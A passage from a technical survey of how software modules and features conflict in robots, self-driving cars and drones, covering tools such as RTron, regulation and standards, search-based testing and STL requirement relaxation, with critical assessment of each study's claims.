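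AEROS's lead over two established methods owes little to its safety layer and is mostly evidence for recovering and trying again. With the policy check switched off, AEROS still completed every trial. Without its recovery actions, which reset the scene after a failure, its average fell to 91.7%, slightly below the 92.7% of the established methods. The researchers had written their own versions of those methods, and their behaviour tree left out the recovery branches that the original software supports. It also gave up after three retries. If each attempt fails 90% of the time, three independent attempts succeed with probability 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%, which is close to the 27.7% that the two established methods scored at that failure rate.

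One experiment added a module to a running robot. After the agent finished the dumplings, the researchers loaded the table-cleaning module, and the agent found the new skills and cleaned the table in all 100 trials. The runtime accepts any well-formed module, so the loading could not fail. The two modules worked one after the other. AEROS has a notation for running skills in parallel, but none of the eight experiments ran skills from two modules at once.

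The paper makes a stronger claim in its formal section, that safety is "compositional and system-wide" because the runtime enforces the same safety conditions whichever module supplies the skill. This holds only if the conditions cover the hazard and the runtime acts early enough. For example, one condition might require the robot to stay at least 10 cm from any obstacle, while a newly installed delivery module drives at a permitted 1 m/s. A robot that brakes at 2.5 m/s² needs 20 cm to stop from that speed, so a runtime that refuses only the command that would take the robot inside the 10 cm acts too late. To prevent this, someone has to work out in advance which speeds are safe at which distances, and that calculation involves the new module, the brakes and the sensors together.

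A single agent does help with direct interactions, because one program selects each action and two modules can't control the arm at the same time. But Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the whole robot halts if the agent crashes. They tested only two modules, with 12 skills between them, and six rules, and they have not yet validated the design on a physical robot.

### What European law requires

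From 20 January 2027, the Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, will require robot makers who sell in the European Union to keep records of some of this software. It replaces a directive from 2006. The original text gave the date as 14 January 2027, but a correction in July 2023 changed it.

Section 1.1.9 of Annex III requires a machine to identify the installed software it needs to operate safely, and to provide that information at all times in an easily accessible form. The machine must also collect evidence of any legitimate or illegitimate intervention in its software, or change to the software or its configuration. The manufacturer must protect safety-critical software and data against accidental and deliberate corruption. Section 1.2.1 also requires a log of interventions and of the versions of safety software uploaded after the machine went on sale. The log must remain available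 for five years after each upload, so that the manufacturer can demonstrate compliance if an authority asks.

After an accident, investigators could use these records to establish which version of the emergency-stop software was running and whether someone had changed it the week before. The records would be less useful for investigating a conflict between modules. The robot does not need a downloaded dance to operate safely, so the dance need not appear in the list of safety software, even if it made the robot fall on someone. The duty to collect evidence of changes is broader and should cover the dance's installation. Neither duty requires anyone to test the dance with the robot's other modules.

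That task falls under the manufacturer's general duty to assess risks, but an app store makes it harder to tell who the manufacturer is. The Regulation treats a digital change as a "substantial modification" if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk enough to require certain new protective measures. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's legal duties for the part of the machine it affects, except private individuals who modify their own machine for their own use. A company that installs an unofficial module on its warehouse robots could therefore become their legal manufacturer. A robot maker that runs a store for outside developers' modules will find it difficult to argue that it did not foresee their installation. On that reading, the maker has to assess those modules and the combinations in which users install them.

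### What ISO 22166 asks of module makers

The ISO 22166 series is the international standard for building service robots from modules. Part 1, published in 2021, contains general requirements and guidelines for people who design modules and people who assemble them into robots. It includes guidance on applying existing safety and security standards to modules but, according to its scope, is not itself a safety standard. Companies follow it voluntarily unless a contract or law requires it.

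Part 201, from 2024, sets out a common information model, a standard description that accompanies each module. The description covers the module's identity, properties, inputs and outputs, services, and safety and security characteristics. Because software can read this description, an installer could automatically reject a module whose inputs the robot cannot supply.

If module makers also stated their assumptions, such as a top speed or a minimum sensor range, the description could serve as a contract. The installer could then detect a delivery module that would drive the robot too fast for its brakes.

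## Scanning 110 robot applications for risky interactions

App-store checks miss faults in the connections between modules. Xu and colleagues built RTron, a tool that searches the connections in an assembled ROS application for places where one node could disrupt another. The developer can then insert an extra node there to control what passes between them.

The researchers were mainly worried about sabotage, in which a developer downloads a free package that turns out to be malicious. But the search doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. RTron would also flag the cleaning robot's path follower and obstacle avoider, though neither is malicious, because both publish velocities on the same topic.

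### What RTron looks for

The developer launches the application in a simulator and runs a single command. RTron then builds a graph showing which nodes publish on each topic and which subscribe to it, and searches the graph for three kinds of risk.

A shared-state risk (a "general risk" in the paper) arises from a direct interaction in which several nodes write the same robot state, such as its velocity or destination, and send it to the same receiver. One node can then override the others or drown them out.

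A speed risk ("robot-specific") is a speed limit too high for the camera's frame rate. A robot that moves at v metres per second and processes f images per second travels v/f metres between images. At ten images per second, a robot travels 2.2 cm between images at 0.22 m/s and 20 cm at 2 m/s. This interaction is indirect because the node that sets the limit and the node that recognises obstacles may never exchange a message.

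A mission-specific risk is an action that breaks a rule of the robot's job. In the paper's examples, a robot vacuum must be off while its owner sleeps, and a robot arm must not grasp anything above its weight limit.

RTron finds the nodes involved by matching names and message types. A message type is the format of the data on a topic, such as a velocity or an image.

| Risk | What RTron searches for |
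| --- | --- |
| Shared state, one topic | A topic with more than one publisher |
| Shared state, several topics | A node that subscribes to two or more topics of the same message type |
| Speed, the limit | A topic that carries a single number and has "max_vel" in its name |
| Speed, the camera | A node that receives images and publishes on a topic with a word such as "detect", "people" or "face" in its name |
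| Mission, the event | A topic that carries one of eight standard sensor types, such as battery state or temperature, or has "detect" in its name |
| Mission, the action | A topic that carries velocities, arm trajectories or audio, or has "goal" in its name |

The search is fast because none of these rules depends on what a node computes. In the nine applications that Xu and colleagues timed, the slowest search for any one kind of risk took about four seconds.

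### Coordination nodes

RTron addresses these risks with a coordination node, which works like a multiplexer with a choice of rules. For a shared-state risk, the developer redirects the competing nodes' topics to the coordination node, which forwards permitted messages to the original receiver. The original nodes' code stays the same.

The developer chooses among four policies:

- Block stops a chosen source completely.
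- A first-in-first-out queue passes commands on in order of arrival, with a time limit.
- A priority queue passes on the highest-ranked source, but turns to the next one if the first stays silent past a time limit.
- Preemption lets a higher-ranked source interrupt a lower one immediately.

The right choice depends on the data. A new destination normally cancels the trip in progress, so Xu and colleagues recommend a queue for destinations. Velocities must take effect at once, so they recommend preemption. Sensor messages usually complement one another rather than compete.

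For a speed risk, a small monitor node measures how often the recognition node publishes results. The coordination node then caps the speed at v_max = k·f, where f is the measured rate and k is a constant the developer sets. Users can also set a fixed limit, for instance in a crowded building.

The proportional rule ignores braking distance, which grows with the square of speed. Suppose a robot can detect obstacles at most 1 m away, needs one image to do so, and brakes at 2.5 m/s². It stops in time if v/f + v²/(2 × 2.5) is at most 1 m. At five images per second the highest safe speed is 1.8 m/s, and at ten it is only 2.0 m/s. A developer who set k correctly at five images per second would allow 3.6 m/s at ten, and from that speed the robot needs 2.9 m to stop. The fixed limit would prevent this if someone set it low enough.

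For mission risks, a single coordination node receives all the events and controls all the actions. The user writes rules, such as "do not move once the target object is in view", and the node's only policy is to block actions that break them. Blocking can keep a vacuum off at night, but it cannot make a robot act, as some of the paper's mission rules require. For example, a companion robot must send an alert when its user is in danger, and a warehouse vehicle must recharge when its battery is low.

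### Three sources of velocity commands

In the paper's main example of a priority queue, three nodes send velocities to the same wheels: the navigation software, a node that passes on an operator's remote-control commands, and a safety controller. The developer ranks the safety controller first and the operator second, with a time-out of 0.2 seconds.

Suppose navigation is driving the robot at 0.3 m/s when the safety controller detects a box and starts sending stop commands ten times a second. The coordination node passes on only those commands, and the robot stops. When someone removes the box, the safety controller stops sending them. After 0.2 seconds without a stop command, the coordination node accepts commands from the operator, or from navigation if nobody is using the remote control.

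The weakness of this arrangement is that the safety controller sends nothing when it sees a clear path, and also sends nothing when it has crashed. If the controller crashed while the robot stood 30 cm from the box, the coordination node would wait 0.2 seconds and then let the navigation module drive on, and the robot would hit the box about a second later. In a safer design, the controller would send a regular "all clear" signal, and the robot would stop if that signal ceased.

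### What the scan found

Xu and colleagues ran RTron on 110 open-source applications from a ROS showcase website, written for 24 robots that included wheeled bases, robots with arms, drones and humanoids. Most of the applications do one thing, such as remote control (23 applications) or navigation (22), and only one is for autonomous driving. All four speed-limit nodes that RTron found were in the autonomous driving application, so this part of the test provides little evidence of how well the "max_vel" rule works in other applications.

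They then tried RTron on four larger applications: a household helper, a small robot on a model race track (AutoRace), and two widely used self-driving systems, Baidu's Apollo and the open-source Autoware. RTron reported 198 high-risk interactions in total. The table shows where the shared-state risks required coordination nodes.

| Application | Nodes | Topics | In perception | In planning | In control |
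| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Household | 21 | 125 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| AutoRace | 25 | 112 | 16 | 2 | 4 |
| Apollo | 21 | 39 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Autoware | 38 | 218 | 11 | 3 | 2 |

Perception accounts for 39 of these 56 coordination nodes, although the paper says that perception messages do not contend. In the household application, RTron flagged a camera's colour and depth images because both go to the same object finder. The object finder needs both, so a developer who ranked one above the other could stop it from working. In AutoRace, RTron flagged the detected lane and the speed limit as a shared state because both are plain numbers sent to the same node.

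Some of the flagged interactions are real conflicts. In the household application, the navigation software and a keyboard remote control both publish on cmd_vel, as the cleaning robot's modules do. The figure of 198 is therefore best read as the number of places a developer should check, rather than the number that would cause trouble.

The coordination nodes themselves add little delay. Ten in a row slowed a message by about 5 milliseconds, and the researchers cite a limit of 100 milliseconds for a self-driving car to process a traffic situation.

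They also tested one case of each risk on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, but ran the speed case only in simulation because a real collision could have caused damage. In the shared-state case, one node sent wrong velocities as the robot drove along a corridor, and the robot crashed. Preemption prevented this by ranking navigation above the faulty node. In the mission case, the robot received a false destination in an area with poor wireless reception, lost contact with the server that did part of its computing, and stopped. To block such destinations, the developer has to add a node that checks whether the robot is in that area. In the speed case, the simulated robot hit an obstacle after its speed limit rose from 0.22 to 2 m/s. Fixing the limit at 0.22 m/s prevented the collision.

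These tests show that the coordination nodes work once someone has configured them for a known fault. In the corridor test, the faulty node was meant to be a safety controller. A developer who followed the paper's three-source example would have ranked it first and given it control of the wheels.

### Did RTron find every risk?

Xu and colleagues write in their abstract that RTron can "correctly identify and mitigate all potential risks". For the 110 applications, this means RTron found every instance of the patterns it searches for. Xu and colleagues defined the three classes of risk, wrote the rules that detect them, and checked the results against the same patterns of connections, names and types, rather than against an independent list of failures. The AEROS safety check had a perfect score for a similar reason.

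The rules can miss even the risks they were written for. If a developer renamed the topic "/control/max_vel" to "/control/speed_cap", the robot would behave the same, but RTron would no longer find the node that sets its speed limit. According to the paper, RTron needs the source code and may fail on applications that don't follow the standard structure. RTron also works from a simulated run, so its graph may omit a node that starts only in unusual circumstances, such as a recovery routine.

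In a longer version of the study, *Function Interaction Risks in Robot Apps*, Xu, Bao and colleagues try to show that the standard structure is common. They sorted 941 ROS code repositories into 17 types of function, such as localization and path planning. For the 14 types that sense, plan, control or drive hardware, their program recognised the type automatically in 88.5% of cases, and they classified the rest by hand. They then joined the types into one general graph according to the messages they exchange. The survey supports the idea that most ROS software falls into familiar categories. However, 340 of the repositories had no description of what they did, which is a reason to be careful with a method that relies on developers' naming habits.

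Other risks fall outside the three classes. RTron has no rule for the cleaning robot shuttling back and forth in front of the chair leg, and a mission rule about the chair could only block one of the two modules. The search would also miss the interference between the two sets of radars on Uber's test car, because the radio waves do not travel on a ROS topic.

The claim about mitigation is even weaker, because it depends on developers choosing the right policies and rankings and on users thinking of every mission rule in advance.

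### Searching the code of a self-driving car

RTron's graph shows that a message reaches a node but not what the node does with it, which often decides whether an interaction matters. In *Detecting Feature-Interaction Symptoms in Automotive Software using Lightweight Analysis*, Muscedere, Hackman and colleagues (2019) looked inside the nodes by analysing source code without running it. They studied Autonomoose, the University of Waterloo's self-driving software for a modified Lincoln MKZ. The software had 14 features and about 74,000 lines of C++.

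Their program, Rex, reads the code and records simple facts, such as which function calls another, which function writes a variable, and which feature publishes on a topic. A second program, Grok, links these facts into chains. Suppose a function in the cleaning robot receives each new range reading and stores it in a variable, *distance*. The code then copies *distance* to *gap*, and an if-statement tests *gap* to decide whether to stop. Rex records each step separately, and Grok links them to show that an incoming message can change what the robot does.

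Let R be the set of all direct links. Grok computes the transitive closure R⁺, which contains every pair joined by a chain of one or more links. It then keeps the pairs (a, x) in R⁺ where a is a function that receives messages and x is a variable that determines which branch of the code runs.

The researchers searched for five patterns, and one of them judged by hand which warnings deserved further investigation.

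| Pattern | Warnings | Judged probable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A feature's message comes back to it | 1 | 1 |
| Several features publish to one receiver | 0 | 0 |
| Messages from different features change the same variable | 11 | 2 |
| A message changes the receiver's behaviour | 1,368 | 122 |
| A message changes what the receiver publishes | 64 | 25 |

About 10% of the 1,444 warnings were probable interactions, and these were often intended. An engineer from the Autonomoose project looked at ten random warnings about changed behaviour and found none of them interesting, because a message is supposed to affect the feature that receives it. But the sample was small enough to miss useful warnings. If 9% of those warnings were worth pursuing, a random ten would include none of them about 39% of the time.

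The engineer was more interested in the warnings about changed publishing, and rated six out of ten as probable. Muscedere and colleagues had dismissed four of those six as unlikely. All four involved long chains of function calls and assignments, the interactions developers most easily overlook. The researchers therefore suggest listing the warnings with the longest chains first. A similar ranking might make RTron's 198 results easier to use, but RTron would need to analyze what happens inside each node.

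The researchers found it encouraging that no features shared a channel. But Rex cannot always determine a topic's name when the code stores it in a variable. If two features use different variables for the same topic, Rex treats them as unconnected, and Grok cannot report the shared channel. RTron avoids this problem because the variables already have their values when the application runs. Rex can examine code that seldom runs, which RTron may miss, so a developer would learn more from using both.

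### Recovering the module graph in 2026

Newer tools try to recover the whole graph from the code with the help of language models. This is hard because a ROS 2 system's structure is spread over many files. The source code defines the nodes, but separate launch files specify which ones start, and can rename their topics or include other launch files.

In *Modeling and Recovering Hierarchical Structural Architectures of ROS 2 Systems*, Benchat, Briechle and colleagues (2026) used fixed rules to find the nodes in the source code. Language-model agents then drew a diagram of each node and one of the system that the launch files assemble. The researchers compared these diagrams with ones experts had made by hand, measuring precision (the share of recovered elements that are correct) and recall (the share of real elements that were recovered).

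On a small artificial system, the tool recovered the individual nodes perfectly, and its diagrams of the assembled system had a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.75. On a part of Autoware with about 14,000 lines of code, recall fell to 0.55 for individual nodes and 0.35 for the assembled system. Everything in the assembled diagrams was correct, but they left out about two-thirds of what they should have included. Autoware's programmers often build nodes on top of other classes and wrap publishers in helper code, which hides the patterns the tool looks for.

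*Towards LLM-Assisted Architecture Recovery for Real-World ROS 2 Systems*, a follow-up by the same group (Briechle, Chanchad and colleagues, 2026), adds an intermediate step. The tool lists all the nodes and writes out how the launch files fit together before the language model draws the system. On a two-armed robot that takes apart toy-brick constructions, this gave a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.95.

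Briechle and colleagues present this as progress on a more complex system, and its ten nodes perform more varied tasks than those in the earlier tests. But the robot has only about 1,500 lines of code and one launch file, which starts each node once and includes no other files. The test therefore avoided most of the launch-file complications that had caused trouble before. The new method may handle them better, but showing this would require a test on Autoware.

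Neither tool searches for conflicts. They could supply the graph for such a search without a simulated run, but the search could miss conflicts if the graph were incomplete, because RTron's rule for shared topics works only if at least two publishers are in the graph. If a tool found each publisher independently with a probability equal to its recall, it would find both publishers in a conflicting pair about 90% of the time at a recall of 0.95 and about 12% of the time at 0.35.

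## Conflicting features in self-driving cars and drones

A graph of modules can show that two features both command a car's brakes, but not whether they ever send contradictory commands at the same time. To find that out, engineers can exhaustively check a model of the features' behavior, or run the features in a simulator and search for situations in which they fail. If a conflict goes undetected by both methods, the vehicle has to resolve it while moving.

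### Contradictory requests to one actuator

Conflicts between a car's features appear at its actuators, whatever the features are for. *Modelling Feature Interactions in the Automotive Domain* (Juarez-Dominguez, Day and Joyce, 2008) therefore defines conflicts by actuator. A car has about 10 to 20 actuators, including the brakes, throttle and steering, and the list rarely changes between projects. An expert supplies the list and notes which actuators affect the same physical quantity, such as the brakes and throttle, which both change the car's speed. A program can then generate the properties to check without any information about the individual features.

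The table gives the rules for actuators that are told how much force to apply. X₁ and X₂ are requests from two features to the same actuator, and X and Y are requests to two different actuators. The examples are invented.

| Conflict | Condition | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One actuator, same moment | X₁ and X₂ differ by more than a set amount | One feature requests throttle 40 and another requests 10 |
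| One actuator, different moments | The new request differs from the last by more than a set amount, and the last was recent | A feature requests throttle 10 while the throttle is still opening to 100 |
| Two actuators, same moment | X and Y are both above their limits | One feature brakes hard while another accelerates |
| Two actuators, different moments | X is above its limit, and Y was above its own a short time ago | A feature brakes just after another opened the throttle |

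Machinery responds slowly, so two requests made at different moments can still conflict, and the rules for different moments are needed to cover these cases. An expert also chooses the limits, and the search is only as complete as the expert's knowledge.

The paper's rule for actuators that are only on or off flags any two different values. This works for two requests to one brake. If the rule were applied to a brake and a throttle, it would flag ordinary braking, when the brake is on and the throttle is off, but would not flag both being on at once. An engineer would have to adapt the rule for that pair.

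Carmakers often design features as state machines in a diagram language called Stateflow. The researchers translate these diagrams into the input language of SMV, a model checker. A Stateflow feature with several parts runs them in sequence, so one feature might need three steps to process a sensor reading while another needs one. The faster feature could then start on the next reading before the slower one had finished. SMV would compare requests based on different readings and might report a conflict that could not occur. The researchers prevent this by making the faster feature wait, with its outputs unchanged, and comparing requests only when every feature has finished.

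Each property has the form "eventually, these two requests conflict". A model checker normally tests whether a property holds in every possible run, so this one would fail if the conflict occurred in some runs but not others. It is safer to use SMV to check that the conflict never occurs. A single run that contains the conflict then disproves the property, and SMV can output that run for the engineer.

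Juarez-Dominguez and colleagues argue that cars suit this method better than telephone networks do. The carmaker fixes the set of features before sale, each feature exists once per car, and the possible actuator values are known. Telephone subscribers add features later, and one call can involve several copies of the same feature. A robot with an app store is more like the telephone network, because its owner can install a module that the model does not include.

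The paper gives no detection results because the case studies were still under way. The researchers expected the number of states to become a problem in larger models.

### Searching a simulator for failures

In *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search*, Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues (2018) doubted that model checkers could handle carmakers' detailed models, which compute the continuous motion of cars and pedestrians. They instead ran the models in a simulator and searched for inputs that made the features fail together.

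Researchers tested SafeDrive, a partial self-driving system from the Luxembourg company IEE. It has four features: cruise control that follows the car ahead, traffic-sign recognition, pedestrian protection, and emergency braking for other obstacles. An integration component receives all their commands and selects which ones to send to the actuators. IEE's engineers had written two versions of its rules, each intended to resolve the conflicts they knew about.

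Such rules are hard to get right because the best choice can depend on the situation. Suppose the car ahead accelerates through an orange light. Cruise control follows it, while sign recognition brakes for the coming red. Engineers might give sign recognition priority whenever the car can stop safely, but that depends on its speed, the distance to the car behind, the road and the weather.

Each test is a list of nine values. Four describe the pedestrian's starting position, direction and speed. The other five are the speed of the car under test, the speed and starting position of the car ahead, the position of a traffic sign, and one of ten levels of fog. Simulating each test can take a few minutes, so the researchers could not try every combination.

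Each test receives a score for every pairing of a branch in the integration component's rules with one of five safety requirements, such as "no collision with pedestrians". These scores guide the search. Each score combines three measures, and a lower score means the test is closer to exposing a failure.

| Score | What the test has achieved |
| --- | --- |
| Above 2 | It has not yet made the component run that branch |
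| Above 1, up to 2 | The branch has run, but the component has not replaced the responsible feature's command with a less safe one |
| Above 0, up to 1 | The component has done so, but the car still meets the requirement |
| 0 | The car violates the requirement |

Suppose pedestrian protection requests 80% braking, the component sends 40%, and the car passes 3 m from the pedestrian. The search converts a distance x into x/(x + 1), so this test scores 3/4, and a collision would score 0. Another test in which the car passes 1 m from the pedestrian scores 1/2, and the search ranks it higher because its score is lower.

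The search begins with a varied set of tests. It combines pairs of them, makes small random changes, and keeps the lowest-scoring test for each target it has not yet reached. The researchers counted a violation as an interaction failure only if it disappeared when they ran the responsible feature alone.

They compared this score with two simpler ones, using the same search algorithm. The table shows the average number of failures found in 12 hours, over 20 runs.

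| What the score measures | First version | Second version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Branches, unsafe overriding and violations | 5.9 | 7.2 |
| Branches and violations | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Branches only | 0.4 | 1.8 |

Every run exercised every branch of the integration component, even the runs that found almost no failures. A test suite can therefore run each of the engineers' rules at least once and still miss most of the situations in which a rule is wrong.

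The comparison is strong evidence for including unsafe overriding in the score. It is weaker evidence of how many separate faults SafeDrive had, because one bad rule can cause several tests to fail. According to the paper, IEE's engineers confirmed that the detected failures were real and previously unknown, but the researchers showed them only four, chosen at random. The engineers confirmed all four and saw how to change the rules. The number of failures found levelled off after about ten hours, but others may have remained, and every simulated scene had only one pedestrian, one car ahead and one sign.

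In *Automated Repair of Feature Interaction Failures in Automated Driving Systems* (2020), the same five researchers automated the repair of the integration rules. Their program searches for rule changes that remove the failures, starting with the most severe. It resolved the failures in two industrial systems, each with four features, in under 16 hours and outperformed existing repair tools. An engineer would still need to search the repaired system for failures, because a repaired rule could fail in a situation that the repair tests did not include.

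### When checking pairs is enough

Ben Abdessalem and colleagues ran all four features together, so their search could find conflicts among any number of them. When there are many features, checking two at a time takes much less work. Researchers have long disagreed about whether checking pairs is enough. Fantechi, Gnesi and Semini proved in *Optimizing Feature Interaction Detection* that it is enough under certain assumptions.

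In their framework, a feature is a condition C and a list of actions A. The state of the system consists of statements that are true or false, such as "the train is in a tunnel". When C is true, the feature may act, and its actions make certain statements true or false. All features share this state and act one at a time, in any order, and nothing interrupts a feature partway through its list.

Two features conflict if, in some state where both may act, one feature makes the other's condition false or the final state depends on which acts first.

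The paper's example is a metro train with these three features, among others:

- If a sensor detects smoke, raise the fire alarm.
- If the alarm is on and the train is running, apply the emergency brake.
- If the train is in a tunnel, disable the emergency brake.

Once the alarm is on, the second and third features conflict by themselves, because one applies the brake and the other disables it. This is true even though the conflict caused by smoke in a tunnel seems to need all three features.

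The proof shows that whenever three features conflict, two of them conflict even without the third. Suppose all three may act in some state, but the outcome depends on their order. If one feature can no longer act because another made its condition false, those two conflict. Otherwise, all three act in every order, but some statement ends up true after one order and false after another. One feature must then make the statement true and another must make it false. Those two conflict because whichever acts last determines whether the statement is true.

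Installing two features at a time and observing the result can miss conflicts between them. A test train with only the second and third features would never raise the alarm, so it would pass. To find the conflict, an engineer has to start from a state in which the alarm is already on, even if neither feature can turn it on. Fantechi and colleagues construct such a state by combining the two features' conditions.

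Their framework also leaves out shared resources whose use adds up across modules, such as memory and computing time. If three modules each need 40% of a processor, any two can run together at 80%, but all three would need 120% and overload it. The researchers acknowledge that such conflicts can require three or more features. They also exclude errors in code that the compiler includes only when a customer selects certain options, because they regard these as ordinary coding mistakes that checking the program with every option switched on should find.

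In *Using Formal Analysis and Search-based Techniques to Address the Assurance of Cyber-Physical Systems*, DeVries (2017) argues for checking more than pairs of features. He cites a study that found interactions among more than two features in every system it analysed, and his own model of a car's braking system contains an interaction among three. This need not contradict the proof, because DeVries defines interaction more broadly, as features meeting their requirements separately but not together, for whatever reason.

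For each feature, DeVries's tool, Phorcys, uses a constraint solver to check whether any combination of the others could prevent that feature from meeting its requirements, without listing every combination. With 20 features, an engineer has at most 20 results to assess instead of a possible million, although each check covers many combinations and may take a long time.

Whether checking modules in pairs is enough depends partly on how the robot combines their commands. If each new speed command replaces the last, a conflict among three modules should also appear between two of them. If the robot adds the commands together, or the modules share a battery, engineers need to check larger groups as well.

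### A score for how badly a robot misses a requirement

Some conflicts arise only in situations that nobody tested. Chu and colleagues consider a drone carrying an organ to a hospital when turbulence drains its battery. One feature directs the drone to the nearest land when the charge falls below 10%, and another keeps it flying towards the hospital. If landing always takes priority, the drone lands safely but the organ may arrive too late. The drone might complete the delivery if the landing feature waited until 5%, or if the drone flew more slowly and landed at 8%.

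To relax requirements no further than necessary, software needs to measure how far the drone would fall short of them. Chu and colleagues use signal temporal logic (STL), a notation for requirements on quantities that change over time. Its basic statements have the form f(s(t)) > 0, where s(t) stands for the readings at time t. For example, "the distance is more than 10 m" becomes d(t) − 10 > 0. The operator □ means "at every moment" and ◇ means "at some moment", each within a stated interval. So □[0,4] (d(t) − 10 > 0) means that the distance stays above 10 m from 0 to 4 seconds.

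STL assigns each requirement a robustness score, ρ, which is positive if the readings satisfy the requirement and negative if they violate it. The score of a basic statement is the value of f. The score for □ is the lowest score in the interval, and the score for ◇ is the highest. When "and" joins two requirements, the combined score is the lower of the two.

Suppose a drone must stay at least 10 m from another drone, and readings taken once a second are 12, 11, 9, 10 and 12 m. Subtracting 10 gives 2, 1, −1, 0 and 2. The robustness is the lowest of these, −1, meaning the drone came 1 m too close. If the limit is relaxed to 9 m, the differences become 3, 2, 0, 1 and 3, and the robustness rises to 0, so the drone meets the new limit with no margin. Chu and colleagues require robustness strictly above zero, so their software would have to relax the limit slightly more, for instance to 8.9 m.

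The score depends only on the worst moment, so five readings of 9 m would also have a robustness of −1, although the drone would have been too close for much longer.

A requirement can also be relaxed by changing the period it covers. In one of the paper's examples, a drone must stay above 5 m for two seconds, but its altitude readings are 6, 3 and 5.5 m, so the robustness is −2. If the requirement covers only the first reading, the robustness rises to 1. The drone still drops to 3 m a second later, so higher robustness does not necessarily mean safer flight. Someone has to decide which parts of a requirement the software may change, and by how much.

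### Finding the smallest relaxation

For each requirement, the user specifies an original version and a minimal version, which is the weakest the user will accept. In one of the paper's tests, the original version requires a surveillance drone to stay more than 10 m from a drone chasing it, and the minimal version requires more than 2 m.

When two features try to change the same thing, such as the drone's direction, a program called the resolver takes over. It has a model of the drone's environment, which predicts how each possible action would change the drone's position, speed and battery charge. The resolver then chooses a sequence of actions and an amount of relaxation for each requirement that together minimise

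Δ₁ + Δ₂, where Δ = ρ(relaxed requirement) − ρ(original requirement).

The predicted flight must satisfy both relaxed requirements, and neither may be weaker than its minimal version. This is a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers and every relation is linear. Commercial solvers can solve small ones quickly. The resolver sends the drone the chosen actions, which may differ from what either feature requested.

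Suppose the surveillance drone is in a 24 m gap between its chaser and the boundary of its permitted area. It should stay 10 m from the chaser and 20 m from the boundary, which would take 30 m, so the gap is 6 m too small. If the drone flies 7 m from the chaser and 17 m from the boundary, each requirement is relaxed by 3 m. If it flies 10 m from the chaser and 14 m from the boundary, only the boundary requirement is relaxed, by 6 m. The total relaxation is 6 m in both cases, so the formula ranks them equally.

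The formula has no weights, which matters if one violation is worse than the other. Chu and colleagues say that their method works best for requirements of equal importance. An engineer who cared more about avoiding the chaser could raise the minimum distance from it.

### Tests on a simulated drone

Chu and colleagues built the resolver on PX4, an open-source autopilot for consumer and industrial drones, and tested it in simulation with four features. In one study, the delivery planner conflicted with the landing feature. In the other, the feature that keeps the drone inside its boundary conflicted with the one that evades the chaser. The researchers did not test a conflict among three or four features.

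Each study used 25 randomly generated scenarios with different starting points, speeds, destinations and map sizes. Each scenario ran four times, for a total of 100 runs per study. Two runs used a fixed priority, with a different feature ranked first each time. The other two used the resolver, with a different feature as the fallback each time in case the resolver found no solution.

The paper reports robustness against the original requirements while both features were active. It does not report how many organs arrived or how many drones crashed. On average across the two requirements, the resolver scored higher than fixed priorities in both studies. In the organ study, both methods had negative scores because flying on and landing are so different that any choice badly violates one requirement.

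As expected, a fixed priority gave the best result for whichever feature it ranked first, and the resolver's results fell between the two extremes. The resolver's advantage is partly built in, because the researchers judged it by robustness, which it is designed to keep high. A count of completed deliveries and safe landings would have been more informative.

The researchers had also expected the resolver to be better at guaranteeing the minimal requirements, but the results did not support this. Unlike the fixed priorities, the resolver met the minimal landing requirement even in its worst run. But its worst run near the boundary had a robustness of −22.26, compared with −46.26 under a fixed priority. If these figures are metres below the original 20 m limit, the drone ended up about 2 m outside the boundary instead of 26 m. That would be a large improvement, but the drone would still have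 hit a wall if there had been one at the boundary.

The resolver took 0.28 seconds on average. The drone's control software ran twice a second, so the resolver had 0.5 seconds for each decision. The researchers noticed no delays, but the average does not rule out an occasional calculation that takes too long. They used a six-core desktop-class processor with 32 GB of memory, and a drone's own computer could be slower. More features would make the calculation larger.

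The results also depend on the environment model, which assumes, for example, that the chaser flies straight at the drone at a fixed speed. DeVries used a small robot car to test a way of detecting broken assumptions. The car's model calculated speed from the throttle and brake. When he turned the car on its back, it applied 80% throttle but its measured speed stayed at zero, and a monitor recorded that the assumption had failed. A similar monitor could warn a drone's resolver that its predictions were no longer reliable.

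### Requirements that should never be relaxed

A safety distance of 10 m usually includes some margin, so a drone can use part of that margin for a few seconds without harm. Other requirements have none. For example, a car that brakes slightly too late for a pedestrian may kill someone, and better performance later cannot make up for it. Chu and colleagues advise against using their method for critical functions such as emergency braking, and recommend a fixed priority instead.

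If such a requirement has to be included, the user can set its permitted relaxation to zero, which makes the original and minimal versions identical. The researchers did this for the organ delivery because they considered timely arrival critical, but they allowed the landing threshold to fall from 40% charge to 20%. An operator flying over a crowded city might instead keep the landing threshold fixed and relax the arrival requirement, since a drone that runs out of power could fall on someone.

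A zero limit prevents the solver from relaxing a requirement, but it cannot guarantee that the drone will meet it. If no flight satisfies both minimal versions, the solver reports failure and the resolver carries out one of the two original commands. In the organ study, neither the resolver nor a fixed priority could guarantee the delivery requirement, even though the solver was not allowed to relax it. Two requirements with zero limits can also conflict, and the robot then needs a ranking, such as one that places obligations above goals.

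### Relaxation since 2024

A drone that has relaxed a requirement should restore it once the conflict ends. *Integrating Graceful Degradation and Recovery through Requirement-driven Adaptation* (2024) treats relaxation and recovery as one problem. It replaces fixed numbers in an STL requirement, such as the time allowed to regain visibility, with adjustable ones. An optimiser then relaxes the requirement no more than necessary when conditions are bad, and tightens it as far as possible when they improve.

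*Counterexample-Guided Interval Weakening* (2026) relaxes only time limits. One of its examples is a mechanical ventilator that must keep running for 120 minutes after a power failure. If the maker can guarantee only 90 minutes, the method gives a weaker requirement that the ventilator can meet. The researchers found time limits that could be relaxed this way in 19 of 62 existing requirements for an autonomous drone, but in few or none of the requirements in several other sets.

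Some requirements depend on conditions that are either true or false rather than on measurable quantities such as distance or charge. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) addresses such requirements written in GR(1), a restricted form of temporal logic from which software can construct a controller automatically. For example, a robot may be required to move only after a door is closed. This requirement cannot be relaxed by a number of metres, so the method needs another way to decide which of two requirements is weaker.

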